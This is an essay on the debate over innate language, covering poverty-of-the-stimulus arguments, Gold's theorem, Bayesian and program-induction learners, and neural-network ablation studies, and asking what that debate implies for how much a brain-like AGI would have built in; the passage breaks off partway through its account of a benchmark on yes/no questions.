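# What the debate over innate language implies for how much of a brain-like AGI would be built in

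## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

Linguistic nativism is the view that children acquire language with the help of innate knowledge or constraints specific to language. The linguist Noam Chomsky proposed it in the mid-twentieth century, and it has since been the leading argument that the human mind begins with specialised knowledge. His opponents, called empiricists, hold that children acquire language with the same mental abilities they use to learn everything else.

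Some researchers expect engineers one day to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system capable of the whole range of intelligent behaviour, that works on the same principles as the human brain. Its builders will have to decide what to build in and what to leave it to learn, and the debate over innate language bears on that decision. If language, the best candidate for built-in knowledge, turns out to need none, then perhaps hardly any human ability needs it, and a brain-like AGI would learn its abilities, and maybe its values too, for itself. This inference involves more steps than it seems to, and some of its terms mean different things to linguists, philosophers and AI researchers.

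### Why language became the strongest case

Philosophers argued about inborn knowledge for two thousand years before linguists did. As Carruthers recounts in *Innateness in Mind*, Plato thought the soul remembered this knowledge from before birth, while Descartes and Leibniz thought God had placed it there. Empiricism then became the orthodoxy in English-speaking philosophy and psychology. According to Gross and Rey in *Innateness*, it remained so until Chomsky's work on language in the 1960s.

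Chomsky argued that the sentences children hear are too poor a sample to account for the subtle system they know as adults. Dupre gives an example in *Innateness and Language*, a 2026 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. English speakers readily turn "Selim will sell his car" into "What will Selim sell?" Nobody turns "Selim will sell his car and his bike" into "What will Selim sell and his bike?", though the step looks much the same and few parents can ever have warned against it. On Chomsky's account, children don't learn this restriction because it comes from an innate, language-specific endowment, which linguists call universal grammar. The argument from thin evidence to innate endowment is known as the poverty of the stimulus.

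Language suited this argument better than arithmetic would have. Linguists can write down what an adult knows as rules precise enough to compare with what the child heard. Nearly every child also succeeds in learning a language. Dupre compares language in this respect to vision and contrasts it with mathematical and musical ability, which vary greatly between people and depend on special training. Kaluli adults in Papua New Guinea believe that infants have no understanding and never treat them as partners in conversation, yet researchers have found no sign that Kaluli children learn to speak late or badly. The oddity about Selim and his bike also has no obvious counterpart in seeing, counting or planning, so it is hard to attribute to a general-purpose faculty.

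The claim about grammar draws on a picture of the mind as a collection of modules, systems that each handle one kind of problem and come with assumptions suited to it. Carruthers gives an example from animals, the Saharan desert ant, which wanders in search of food and then walks straight home across featureless ground. It gets its heading from the sun, estimates distance from its steps, and keeps track of where the nest is. The ant learns something new on every trip, but the system that does this learning works only for navigation. Nativists about language think children have a system of this general kind for grammar.

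Cognitive scientists have since applied Chomsky's observation about thin evidence to other domains, including, as Gross and Rey list them, objects, number, animals, artefacts, minds and morals. Dupre points out that the claims of innate structure in these domains are logically independent. Still, a theorist who has accepted innate structure in one domain finds it easier to accept in another, and language was usually the first. If the case for innate language fails, the cases that relied on it look weaker, although each has evidence of its own.

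The best-known debate over the precedent was between Chomsky and the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, at Royaumont, near Paris, in 1975. Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini edited the proceedings as *Language and Learning*. A French engineering student named Yann LeCun, later a pioneer of modern neural networks, read the book in the 1980s and became convinced that Chomsky had to be wrong. He told the story to Melissa Heikkilä in a Financial Times interview of 2 January 2026, which Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* (2026) quotes. "We learn everything," he said. "Intelligence really is about learning." After reading the book, he looked for the few people still working on neural networks, including Geoffrey Hinton.

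LeCun was recalling a book he had read some forty years earlier, so his account is evidence of the book's influence on him, not of who won the debate. Still, the lesson he drew goes much further than the position he sided with. In Heikkilä's summary, Piaget accepted that the mind has some structure and held that most of language is learnt, while LeCun's own word is "everything".

Chomsky's position was also stranger than the one LeCun rejected. The Language Log post says the young LeCun made the common error of taking Chomsky for a nativist about the origin of knowledge, when Chomsky is really a rationalist. The linguist Mark Liberman explains the difference in a comment on the post. In Chomsky's view, no fundamental aspect of language comes from experience, whether the experience that shapes a single brain or the kind that natural selection stores in the genome. The distinction matters little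 for the question of what a child must learn, because on either view the structure does not come from what the child hears.

### Brain-like AGI, and why language models are evidence without being examples

The term "brain-like AGI" comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes (2026) describes it as an AGI that uses "similar principles of learning and cognition as the human brain". Such an AGI is still hypothetical. Byrnes expects a superintelligent version in 5 to 25 years, but says it could take more or less time.

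He does think the brain runs some form of model-based reinforcement learning, one that AI researchers have not yet invented. Such a system builds a world-model, a learned store of concepts and predictions that it uses to understand its situation and to plan. A reward function, the rule that scores what happens to the system as better or worse, shapes what it plans for. In people, the reward function makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. Programmers would have to write one for a brain-like AGI.

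Today's language models do not belong to this class, however capable they become, because they learn differently. A language model gets its abilities overwhelmingly by imitation. Its makers train it to continue text that people have written, and what it has observed turns directly into what it does. Byrnes considers this unlike anything in biology, including the way people imitate one another. He adds that humans invented language with none to copy, whereas a language model cannot come up with language unless its training data already contain it. Developers do train these models further with rewards, so the distinction depends on how much of their ability comes from imitation. Readers who think "overwhelmingly" is too strong will find the distinction less sharp than Byrnes does.

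Language models matter to the debate because nobody programmed a universal grammar into them. Carruthers, a nativist, calls them an existence proof that a system can acquire linguistic ability through associative learning alone. A more cautious term is "possibility proof", which means a demonstration that something *can* be learned in a given way, whether or not humans learn it that way. Their success refutes the claim that no learner of any kind could master grammar without innate grammar.

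Few nativists need such a strong claim, however, and large language models learn from far more language than children do. By the estimate Carruthers cites, a child under two hears between 3 and 11 million words a year, a tiny fraction of the text used to train a large language model. He thinks it "safe to conclude" that children learn language in nothing like the way these models do. That goes too far if his reason is the amount of data. The gap shows that large commercial models are poor evidence about what a learner could get from the amount of language a child hears. We would need experiments to find out what a similar network would learn from that amount.

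### What "innate" and "language-specific" mean

In a comment on the Language Log post, Jerry Packard defends Chomsky by observing that if you put different organisms in a place where people talk, only the humans will learn to talk. Another commenter replies that there are many skills only humans can pick up from their surroundings. This is a good reply, because Packard's observation shows only that humans have something special built in, which nobody in the dispute denies.

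Dupre's definitions make it possible to say what they do deny. In his usage, a trait is *innate* to the extent that its structure is not explained by the creature's interaction with its environment and the features it extracts from that environment. An innate trait may emerge years after birth, as long as it does not develop by extracting features from the surroundings. It also need not be permanent. Carruthers gives the example of bitter tastes, which repel people from the start but which they can come to enjoy.

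Universality can be evidence that a trait is innate, but it cannot define innateness, because everyone may learn the same thing. Gross and Rey discuss the belief that one has a nose. People would presumably acquire this belief in any environment they were at all likely to grow up in, but they acquire it by noticing their noses. Innateness cannot be defined by appeal to genes either, because practically every trait, including eye colour, results from genes and environment together, and biologists have no common unit for measuring how much each contributes.

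Dupre adds that innate structure supports linguistic nativism only if it is *language-specific*, meaning that the system responsible is dedicated to language and its acquisition. Without this condition, the definition would include people who consider themselves Chomsky's opponents. For example, the psychologist Michael Tomasello has developed one of the most detailed non-nativist accounts of language, and it relies on innate systems for recognising patterns, reading other minds, directing attention, coordinating and collaborating. Tomasello is still an empiricist because children use all of these systems for many things besides language.

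Neither side of this debate believes that the mind starts as a blank slate. Laurence and Margolis (2015), in *Concept Nativism and Neural Plasticity*, remark that if empiricism meant a mind without innate structure, there would be no empiricists, since such a mind could not learn anything. They quote the philosopher W. V. Quine, who described even the behaviourist as "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms". Nativists also accept that people learn. Jerry Fodor once held that nearly all the concepts behind single words are innate, including CARBURETOR, but few agreed with him, even among nativists, and he later gave up the view. Nativists usually hold that people learn through many specialised systems as well as general ones, while empiricists usually hold that a small number of general systems do nearly all of the learning.

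This makes the disagreement narrower than people often assume, but also harder to settle, because specialisation comes in degrees. An innate tendency to group things into units nested inside larger units, for example, would help a child with sentences. An empiricist could accept this tendency if it helped equally with planning a meal or following a tune, but if it worked only on sentences, it would be a small piece of universal grammar. Studying grammar can't show which it is, because the answer depends on facts about the rest of the mind.

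Such a tendency is an example of an *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner favour some generalisations over others before the data decide. No learner can do without one. Take someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 8 and has to continue the series. "Keep doubling" fits what she has seen and predicts 16. "Add two, then four, then six" fits just as well and predicts 14. Statisticians express the bias as a *prior*, a probability that each hypothesis h has before any data d come in, and combine it with the data by Bayes' rule:

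P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h)

Given the starting number, both rules predict the rest of the sequence with certainty, so P(d | h) equals 1 for each. The data cancel out of the comparison, and what remains is the ratio of the priors:

P(doubling | d) / P(adding | d) = P(doubling) / P(adding)

A learner who starts out thinking doubling is ten times as likely as the adding rule still thinks so after three numbers. If the next number is 14, she immediately switches to the adding rule. But if she had given that rule a prior of zero, no evidence could have changed her mind. A bias can be anything from a mild preference that a little data overturns to a prohibition that no data can. When somebody says that language needs only "modest" biases, the word refers to a position on that scale.

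The scale does not specify where a bias comes from or what it is for. A child may have learned it from earlier experience, or it may be innate but fully general. Dupre allows that the innate endowment nativists propose might consist of biases, or of a restricted set of hypotheses, and contain no knowledge. So a writer who uses the term "bias" is not necessarily siding with the empiricists.

### Learning from scratch

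The language debate is about where the structure of an ability comes from, while Byrnes's *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026) asks which parts of the brain do anything useful before they have learned. In the paper, a system *learns from scratch* if its signals at first help the organism no more often than chance would, and it becomes useful only through learning within the individual's lifetime. Two examples are an artificial neural network whose connections start at random strengths and an empty flash drive, which provides no useful information until someone stores some on it.

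A system can satisfy this definition and still have a great deal built in. Byrnes names four things that the genes may supply. The learning algorithm is the set of rules by which neurons and their connections change in response to events. The inference algorithm determines what signals the system sends out at a given moment, based on what it has learned so far. The architecture is the large-scale wiring plan, which fixes what connects to what and where inputs and outputs go. Hyperparameters are settings such as the speed of learning; they can differ between regions and change with age, as they do in the sensitive periods of childhood. Together these give the learner its inductive bias, but no learned content.

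Byrnes allows that the four may be very elaborate. He writes that even if 50,000 parts of the cortex had 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms, he would still say that the cortex learns from scratch, though he does not believe it has that many. If one of those algorithms were useful only for grammar, the cortex would learn from scratch and linguistic nativism would also be true.

Byrnes hypothesizes that the brain has two parts, which *Two subsystems* (2026) calls the *Learning Subsystem* and the *Steering Subsystem*. The Learning Subsystem consists of the regions that he thinks learn from scratch. These include the cortex and the extended striatum, a group of structures beneath it, which together make up about 80 per cent of the brain's volume, and the cerebellum, which makes up about 10 per cent. The Steering Subsystem consists chiefly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, which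 work from birth and supply innate drives and reactions. Mice, for instance, have a brainstem circuit that detects birds overhead and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run. The Steering Subsystem can change with experience, but only in narrow ways. For example, one circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive as it wins more fights.

Byrnes is unsure how many neuroscientists would accept this division, and finds that few of them have considered the question in these terms. He expects firm disagreement from evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who think evolution equipped the cortex with specialised modules.

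A skill can be "learned from scratch" and still be shaped by something innate. Byrnes illustrates this with a made-up example. A bird's brainstem has an innate ability to judge whether a song sounds right, but no instructions for producing one. The young bird makes noises, the brainstem rates them, and a learning algorithm elsewhere in the brain keeps whatever scores well. After enough attempts, the bird sings properly. It learned the whole skill by trial and error, without copying another bird, because the brainstem's innate standard already specified how the song should sound.

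The song is innate by Dupre's definition, because features of the environment do not explain its structure. Carruthers prefers to use "innate" to mean "unlearned", and by that standard the song seems learned and therefore not innate. The two definitions agree for most traits, but they differ when a built-in evaluator trains a learner that started out empty. Byrnes thinks much of human motivation works this way, so Dupre's definition is the safer one to use here.

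The example also shows that evolution can influence what an animal learns without storing any skill in the cortex, by building in the signals that guide learning. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, which enthusiastically adopts Byrnes's division, is by a researcher who had proposed something similar in 2016. He suggested that evolution equipped the brain with many specific cost functions, measures of error that a learner tries to reduce, and that these train different parts of the cortex to learn what the animal needs. Language learning may work in a similar way. Carruthers argues that even people who reject universal grammar must accept that humans have an innate drive to attend to speech and to communicate. In Byrnes's scheme, this drive would come from the Steering Subsystem and would steadily push a cortex that began with no language to acquire some.

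Settling one debate therefore does not settle the other. If the cortex learns from scratch but has a specialised learning algorithm, or a specialised teacher in the brainstem, some form of nativism would still be true. Conversely, if the cortex has useful content already in place about, for example, objects or space, but none about language, both linguistic nativism and Byrnes's hypothesis would be false.

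### The inference in five premises

With these distinctions in hand, the route from the language debate to a brain-like AGI can take the following form:

1. If any ability rests on content built into the cortex, language does.
2. A general learner with modest biases can acquire language from what a child hears.
3. The human cortex is such a learner.
4. What holds for language holds for other abilities.
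5. It holds for values too.

If all five are true, people learn their abilities and values with a general learner, and an AGI that works on the same principles would too.

The first premise gives language its special standing, and it can be read in two ways. On the strict reading, language could not be free of built-in content if some other ability had it. Showing that language needs no such content would then settle the matter for every other ability, and the fourth premise would be superfluous. The history doesn't support this reading. It shows that nativists have argued longest and most carefully about language, but the strongest evidence for built-in content could still lie elsewhere. Carruthers reports that even newborns may be able to tell a group of five things from a group of ten, and newborns have had far less time to learn about quantity than a four-year-old has had to learn grammar.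 (Whether the cortex is responsible for what newborns do is a further question, and Byrnes thinks it is not.) On the weaker reading, language is the best-argued case for built-in content, and losing it would be a serious blow to the general view. This reading is plausible, but the argument then still needs the fourth premise.

The second premise is about what is possible, so neural networks can provide direct evidence on it. "What a child hears" rules out training on a library of text, and "modest" needs a measurable meaning, or else any success will count as modest after the fact. The third premise is about what is actually true of humans. A network that learned English from the speech a child hears would establish the second premise but leave the third open, just as an aeroplane shows that flight is possible without flapping but is little evidence of how birds fly.

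One worry about the fourth premise is that language may be unusually easy to learn from experience. A child is surrounded by people who already speak, and hears millions of examples of language a year. A child learning to find the way home gets far fewer demonstrations. An ability with less evidence to learn from might need more built in, even if nobody has proposed an innate module for it as famous as Chomsky's for language.

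The question of how much is built in needs separate answers for competence and for values. Carruthers complains that discussions of nativism seldom mention motivation. Every mammal has some innate likes and dislikes, such as an attraction to sweet things and an aversion to pain. It learns others on top of these, as children learn to enjoy broccoli after someone has dipped it in peanut butter. Byrnes traces all human desires, including compassion and the love of justice, directly or indirectly to the innate reward function. He can therefore accept that all the knowledge in the cortex is learned and still deny that experience alone determines what a person cares about.

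Byrnes argues that a learning algorithm is far easier to reverse-engineer than the finished product of learning, so a cortex with little built into it would bring brain-like AGI closer. If the cortex did contain a universal grammar, engineers would have to copy it or find a substitute. But an AGI that built its own world-model would store its knowledge in a vast structure that no human had labelled, and a programmer who wanted it to care about curing Alzheimer's disease would have no obvious place to specify that goal. At best, the concept would be somewhere in that structure, and early in training it might not exist yet.

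## The argument that language cannot be learned without innate grammar

Nativists deny the second of the five premises, that a general learner with modest biases can acquire language from what a child hears. Their main reason is the poverty of the stimulus. Dupre sets the argument out as a schema that anyone can fill in with a particular piece of grammar:

1. Children come to know some fact about their language, the target.
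2. They hear a certain body of speech while they are learning.
3. They have general learning mechanisms, which they also use for things other than language.
4. Those mechanisms could not arrive at the target from that speech.
5. Whatever makes up the shortfall is specific to language.

The first four steps imply only that the child brings some bias to the task. As Pearl points out in *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears*, the child may have learned that bias earlier.

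Reflexive pronouns are a convenient example. When an English speaker says "The boy said the girl likes herself", "herself" refers to the girl. A child who understands this could have any of several rules in mind. A loose rule would let a reflexive refer to anyone mentioned earlier who matches it in gender. A nearest-noun rule would make it refer to the last such person. The rule adults follow, or near enough, makes it refer to the subject of its own clause. All three rules give the right answer here, but they differ on other sentences. The loose rule would allow "The boy said the girl likes himself", which adults reject even though its meaning would be clear. In "The girl next to the queen likes herself", the nearest-noun rule would make "herself" refer to the queen, but adults understand it to mean the girl.

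The child must therefore arrive at the clause rule, even though much of what she hears also fits the other two. She uses her abilities to remember word order and match genders for many things, whereas the notions of "clause" and "subject" seem useful only for grammar. She also can't simply be born certain that a reflexive refers to someone inside its clause, because the Mandarin reflexive *ziji* can refer to someone outside it.

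An opponent can object to this argument at several points. Linguists may have misdescribed what adults know, or children may hear more informative speech than nativists suppose. General learning may be more powerful than it looks, or children may also use something like the notion of a clause outside language. Dupre adds that the opponent has to find an answer for every target and every child who reaches it, while the nativist needs only one case that survives the objections.

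### Learning without correction

A child who adopts the loose rule for English won't discover the mistake from what adults say about people liking themselves, because all of it is consistent with that rule. If she wrongly adopts the clause rule for *ziji*, a single clear example will correct her. Linguists call the difficulty in the English case the subset problem. When one grammar allows everything another does and more, correct sentences alone can never contradict the larger one.

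Correction would solve the problem if children got enough of it. Pearl reports that parents seldom correct grammar explicitly, and that children seem to ignore the corrections they get. Parents often repeat a child's faulty sentence in a better form, but the child then has to notice the change and work out that the parent was fixing a mistake, not just varying the wording.

The linguist Geoffrey Sampson thinks the argument is circular. In *There is no language instinct*, he argues that if a language has some property, linguists must have met evidence for it, so the evidence exists and children can use it too. But linguists can invent a sentence like "The boy said the girl likes himself" and ask a speaker whether it is English, which a two-year-old can't do. Sampson also sees the child as a small scientist who makes conjectures and drops the ones that experience refutes. That account faces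 the subset problem, because experience never refutes a rule that allows too many sentences.

One solution is for the child to start with the narrowest hypothesis and widen it only when she must. Dupre describes some striking evidence that children do this with meanings. In English, "Ted did not order pasta or sushi" means that he ordered neither. The matching sentence in Mandarin means only that there was at least one of them he didn't order, which is true in more situations. Yet children learning Mandarin first take it the English way, and so do children learning Japanese, Russian and Turkish, where adults also have the wider reading. They can't have copied this from the adults around them. (Children learning Korean, in a similar test, seemed to pick a reading at random.)

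Dupre thinks this caution looks language-specific, at least initially. It isn't clear why, since a learner who gets only correct examples in any domain has reason to avoid guesses that such examples could never correct.

### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold gave the subset problem its most famous mathematical form in 1967. He treated a language as a set of sentences. A teacher presents the sentences one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, but must eventually present every sentence in the language and never one outside it. After each sentence, the learner guesses which language it is. The learner succeeds if it eventually guesses right and never changes its guess again. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a collection that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language.

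A toy case in which "a" is the only word shows why. The first language contains just "a", the second contains "a" and "aa", the third adds "aaa", and so on. An infinite language contains every such string. A teacher presents strings to a learner that can identify each of the finite languages. The teacher repeats "a" until the learner guesses the first language, which it must eventually do because "a" repeated for ever is a legitimate presentation of that language. The teacher then adds "aa" and alternates the two until the learner guesses the second language, then adds "aaa", and continues this way without end. The teacher thus presents every string in the infinite language and no others, so the infinite language is the right answer, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often. A learner that guessed the infinite language early on would avoid this problem, but it would fail whenever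 the true language stopped at "aaa", because nothing it heard would ever contradict its guess.

Children do learn languages from examples, so many readers concluded that they must start from a restricted range of candidate languages, and that universal grammar supplies the restriction. Yang and Piantadosi (2022) explain in *One model for the learning of language* that few now accept that the theorem bears on children in this way. It assumes a teacher who may order the examples to mislead the learner. It also requires the learner to end up with exactly the right language, though a child who differed from her parents over one sentence in a million would still speak English. And it gives the learner no way to use frequencies, so ten thousand repetitions of "a", with never an "aa", don't count at all against the infinite language.

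Even if all of these assumptions are true, the theorem supports the argument only up to the fourth step of the schema. It implies that the learner's range of candidates must have some limit. The toy proof would no longer apply to a learner that excluded finite languages, and that restriction is hardly a grammar.

### What a learner can infer from frequencies

In his 1969 Stanford thesis, James Horning treated a grammar as something that assigns probabilities to sentences, and assumed that the learner hears sentences drawn according to those probabilities. Under these conditions, correct examples can be enough to learn the grammar. Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi obtained a much more general result in 2007. Their ideal learner considers every possible computation as a hypothesis about the language. From correct examples alone, it learns to predict accurately what it will hear next. Unlike Gold's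 learner, it does not have to identify the right grammar.

Bayes' rule shows how this works. Let N be a narrow grammar, W a wider one that includes it, and d the sentences the learner has heard. Dividing the rule for N by the rule for W gives the odds form:

P(N | d) / P(W | d) = [P(N) / P(W)] × [P(d | N) / P(d | W)]

In words, the odds after hearing the data equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times more probable the data are under one grammar than under the other. Suppose that N allows 100 sentences, all equally likely, and that W allows those and 50 more, also equally likely. A sentence that fits both has a probability of 1/100 under N but only 1/150 under W, because W divides the probability among more sentences. Each such sentence therefore multiplies the odds in favour of N by 1.5, and twenty in a row multiply them by 1.5 to the power 20, or about 3,300. All twenty are consistent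 with W, but if W were true, it would be extremely unlikely that none of the extra 50 sentences came up.

Such shifts can be counted in *bits*, where one bit is a factor of two. Each sentence here shifts the odds towards N by about 0.58 bits, and twenty shift them by 11.7. A learner who began with a bias of 11.7 bits towards W, thinking it about 3,300 times as probable as N, would therefore be undecided after twenty sentences and would favour N after one more. The number of sentences she needs is proportional to her bias in bits, so doubling the bias would double the number. An innate preference for N would reduce the number of sentences she needs to hear.

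Evidence against a wrong rule can accumulate very slowly, however. In a version of English with the loose rule for reflexives, one reflexive in 101 might refer to somebody outside its clause. A child learning actual English never hears one that does, so each reflexive she hears provides only 0.014 bits of evidence against the loose rule, and she needs about 815 of them to overcome the same bias of 11.7 bits. The rarer the sentences that a wrong rule would add, the longer it takes to notice that they are missing, and poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments are usually about rare sentences.

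The calculation also assumes that the child treats what she hears as a fair sample of what people would say, and that she can work out what each grammar predicts. These are substantial assumptions, but they aren't specific to grammar. Dupre describes how Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum applied the same reasoning to the meanings of words. If someone applies the new word "fep" to several dogs and every one is a Dalmatian, then "fep" probably means "Dalmatian", since they would have used a word for dogs in general for other breeds too. Tenenbaum, Amy Perfors and Elizabeth Wonnacott built a model that uses this reasoning to learn that English speakers say "pass someone a suitcase" but never "donate the museum the money". Steven Pinker had thought such exceptions needed a nativist explanation.

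### Programs that find grammars

Perfors, Tenenbaum and Terry Regier used Bayesian comparison in 2011 to test whether a learner could discover that sentences have hierarchical structure, with phrases inside phrases. According to Yang and Piantadosi, they gave their learner a choice of seven grammars, some hierarchical and some not. The learner needed only a small amount of recorded speech to children to select a hierarchical one. Nativists replied that the facts in dispute are much subtler than the presence of hierarchy. The learner could also choose only from grammars that the researchers had written.

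Yang and Piantadosi's learner also has to construct the hypotheses it chooses among. It uses program induction, in which each hypothesis is a computer program, here one that generates strings of symbols. The learner builds these programs from elementary operations, such as joining two strings, removing the first symbol, inserting one string into the middle of another, flipping a coin, or running another program. It gives longer programs lower prior probabilities, then updates towards programs that make the observed strings likely. Nothing in the model identifies its task as linguistic, and Yang and Piantadosi changed only the data, the alphabet and the running time between problems.

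They first tried it on 56 artificial languages that imitate patterns in real ones. In one, each string is a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's ("ab", "aabb", "aaabbb"), much as each "if" in a nested English sentence needs its "then". The model learned most of these languages, often from fewer than ten strings. On a harder one, with equal runs of a's, b's and c's, it was nearly perfect after about ten strings. A learner that only memorised strings would have needed around 100,000. The infinite language from Gold's toy case was also easier for the model to learn than the one that stops at "aaa", because a program that keeps adding a's is shorter than one that stops at three.

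The most English-like test was a small textbook grammar with adjectives, prepositional phrases and clauses inside clauses. The model closely approximated it after a few hundred sentences, each given as a sequence of word classes ("determiner, adjective, noun"). But the model struggled with the language of all strings that contain equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in any order, and it only approximated the English system of auxiliary verbs.

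The success on English is less complete than it sounds, because the score covered only the 100 most probable strings. The model's best programs differed from one another in rarer strings, the kind that matter to a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. Kodner, Caplan and Yang (Charles, not Yuan) (2022), in *Another model not for the learning of language*, also criticized the scoring, objecting among other things that a crude model, which predicts each symbol from the few before it, could score well. Piantadosi and Yang (2022), in *Reply to Kodner et al*, answered that such a model scored well only on languages simple enough for it to represent, and showed it failing on others. This answers the complaint about crude models, but performance on rare sentences remains untested.

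Elliot Murphy and Evelina Leivada objected in another letter that the model learns "strings, not structures". Piantadosi and Yang (2022) are more convincing on this point in *Reply to Murphy and Leivada*, since a learner could hardly generalise to unlimited nesting without representing some structure. But the model doesn't learn what its strings mean. It could perhaps learn that "The boy said the girl likes himself" isn't English, but it couldn't learn who "herself" refers to in "The mother said the girl likes herself". Piantadosi and Yang say that meanings should make learning easier because they provide additional information, but meanings also add to what the child has to learn.

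### How much a speaker has learned

Bits can also measure how much a learner must take in. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, made a deliberately rough estimate of what an English speaker has learned by adulthood. Their best guess is 12.5 million bits, or nearly 2,000 a day for eighteen years. Word meanings account for 12 million of these, assuming a speaker knows 40,000 words and needs about 300 bits for each. The sounds of words account for another 400,000 bits, and syntax for only 697.

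They estimated the figure for syntax by counting the ways to group a sentence's words into nested pairs. A three-word sentence allows two groupings, so picking the right one takes one bit. An eleven-word sentence allows 16,796, so picking the right one takes about 14 bits. They added up the bits for 111 textbook sentences chosen to cover the interesting constructions of English, and gave a range of 134 to 1,394 bits to allow for error.

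The estimate assigns no bits to knowing whether English has the clause rule or the loose one, because the words of "The boy said the girl likes herself" group the same way under both. But even if the true figure were a hundred times larger, syntax would be a small fraction of what people learn about their language. Mollica and Piantadosi conclude that if any language-specific knowledge is innate, it most likely helps with the meanings of words. A nativist can accept the small estimate for syntax, and might even welcome it, because a child with a rich universal grammar would have little syntax left to learn.

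### Whether a child could do the search

A grammar of 697 bits takes little space to store, but there are about 10^210 possible grammars of that length, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the universe, so no learner could examine them one by one. The worked example with N and W left out this search, because somebody had already thought of both. Chater and Vitányi's ideal learner considers every possible program, which no computer can do exactly. Yang and Piantadosi's model searches partly at random, and it ran for seven days on many processors on its fragment of English. They claim only that the problem has a solution, not that children search in the same way.

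Kodner and colleagues point out that some of the languages the model learned belong to classes that are "provably unlearnable under such conditions", and cite a 1994 paper by Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant. Kearns and Valiant showed, roughly, that no fast method can learn every member of certain classes unless some widely used codes are easy to break. Many members could still be easy to learn, so a learner without innate grammar could manage if human languages are among them. They might be, because languages pass from one generation of children to the next, and a construction that children can't learn won't survive.

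This explanation needs time to work, though, and some languages are very young. Deaf children in families that don't sign invent gestures, known as home signs, and Dupre reports that these share many structural properties with spoken languages. Nicaraguan Sign Language grew out of such systems and soon had the characteristic features of other languages. These children ended up with structure that nobody had shown them, so counting frequencies can't fully explain how they got it. A preference for simple programs might help explain it, since it can make a learner's output more regular than its input. But nobody has shown that this preference would produce the *same* features among people who have never met, and whatever does produce them might or might not be specific to language.

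Nativists shorten the search with a theory called principles and parameters, which Chomsky and others developed in the 1980s. It holds that children innately know the few ways in which languages can differ and only have to find out which of these options their own language uses. A few sentences reveal whether verbs come before their objects, as in English, or after them, as in Japanese. Bever, Chomsky and colleagues (2023) still prefer this kind of account and reject the idea that children overcome the poverty of the stimulus by gradual learning with built-in priors. In their view, children "quickly latch onto" the options of their language from a few informative sentences. The theory makes learning easy by assuming a lot of innate knowledge, but evolution would have had to supply that knowledge for language, which Dupre calls a recent trait.

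### Where the hypotheses come from

Bayes' rule only shifts belief among hypotheses that the learner can already represent. Lisa Pearl and Jeffrey Lidz use this point to argue that a Bayesian child still needs language-specific limits on the hypotheses she considers. A related objection to Perfors and her colleagues was that replacing one innate grammar with seven does not reduce how much is built in. By that count, a learner that can represent infinitely many programs would have even more built in.

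Yang and Piantadosi answer with Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library that contains every possible book. Specifying any one of those books would take many pages, but "all possible books" specifies the entire library. In the same way, a short list of operations defines an endless space of programs, so the genes need less information to encode the whole space than to encode one detailed grammar in it. They are right that the whole space takes less information to specify, but a learner with less innate knowledge has a larger space to search, so finding the right grammar takes longer.

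The learner also needs a good guess about where to look, and the choice of operations provides one. A program counts as simple if it is short, and its length depends on which operations come ready-made. If "clause" were one of them, the clause rule for reflexives would be very short. A learner without it would have to build the notion first, which makes the rule longer and so less probable at the start. Suppose that this costs 50 bits. At the rate of the first worked example, that is about 86 more sentences, but at the rate for reflexives it is nearly 3,500. The missing notion doesn't make the rule impossible to learn, and whether the delay matters depends on how much of the right kind of speech children hear. (Experimenters can also put this to the test by training neural networks on a child's amount of language.)

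In his more recent theory, the Minimalist Program, Chomsky tries to reduce the innate part of grammar to as little as possible. The core of the theory is one operation, Merge, which combines two expressions into a larger one. Yang and Piantadosi describe two of their own operations as similar in spirit to Merge, though without the machinery that linguists attach to it. The two sides thus propose to build in rather similar things, and they now disagree mostly about the fifth step of the schema. Chomsky takes Merge to belong to language, whereas Yang and Piantadosi point out that researchers have used operations like theirs to model how people learn numbers and logical rules.

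## What neural networks learn from a child's amount of language

*Innateness and (Large) Language Models* (Dupre, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2026) cites an estimate that a child hears between 2 and 7 million words a year. Recent large language models are trained on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At one and a half tokens per word, a training set of 30 trillion tokens contains about 20 trillion words, nearly 700,000 times as many as a five-year-old who has heard 30 million. Estimates of what children hear by the age of five run from 6 to 60 million words, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 300,000 to 3 million.

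The gap matters most for the rare sentences that nativists argue about. A kind of sentence that a child hears once before starting school could appear hundreds of thousands of times in the model's training text. In the fourth step of their schema, nativists claim that general learning could not reach the target from the speech children hear. The model learned from different data, so its fluency refutes only the stronger claim that no amount of data would be enough.

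To test the fourth step directly, researchers have to train networks on about as much language as a child hears. They can also control exactly what is in the training text, which nobody can do with the language a child hears.

### Taking the evidence away

An ablation study can test a nativist's claim that nobody could learn a certain rule without hearing a kind of sentence that children hardly ever hear. Researchers delete every sentence of that kind from a body of text, train a network on the rest, and test whether it has learned the rule anyway. If it has, the deleted sentences weren't necessary for learning it.

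In 2024, Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald trained a network on text that contained no phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. The network learned the pattern anyway. They argue in *Language models learn rare phenomena from less rare phenomena* that more common constructions provided indirect evidence for it. So even if a child has never heard a construction, it doesn't follow that she couldn't have learned it from her experience. But nativists don't base their case on phrases like this one.

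Xiulin Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, applied the method to four constructions that nativists do rely on. They call their test PoSH-Bench.

The classic construction is the yes/no question. English speakers turn "The man who did read the book will leave" into "Will the man who did read the book leave?" by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. A child could have guessed the simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary, which gives "Did the man who read the book will leave?" Both rules work for most questions, because most statements have only one auxiliary.

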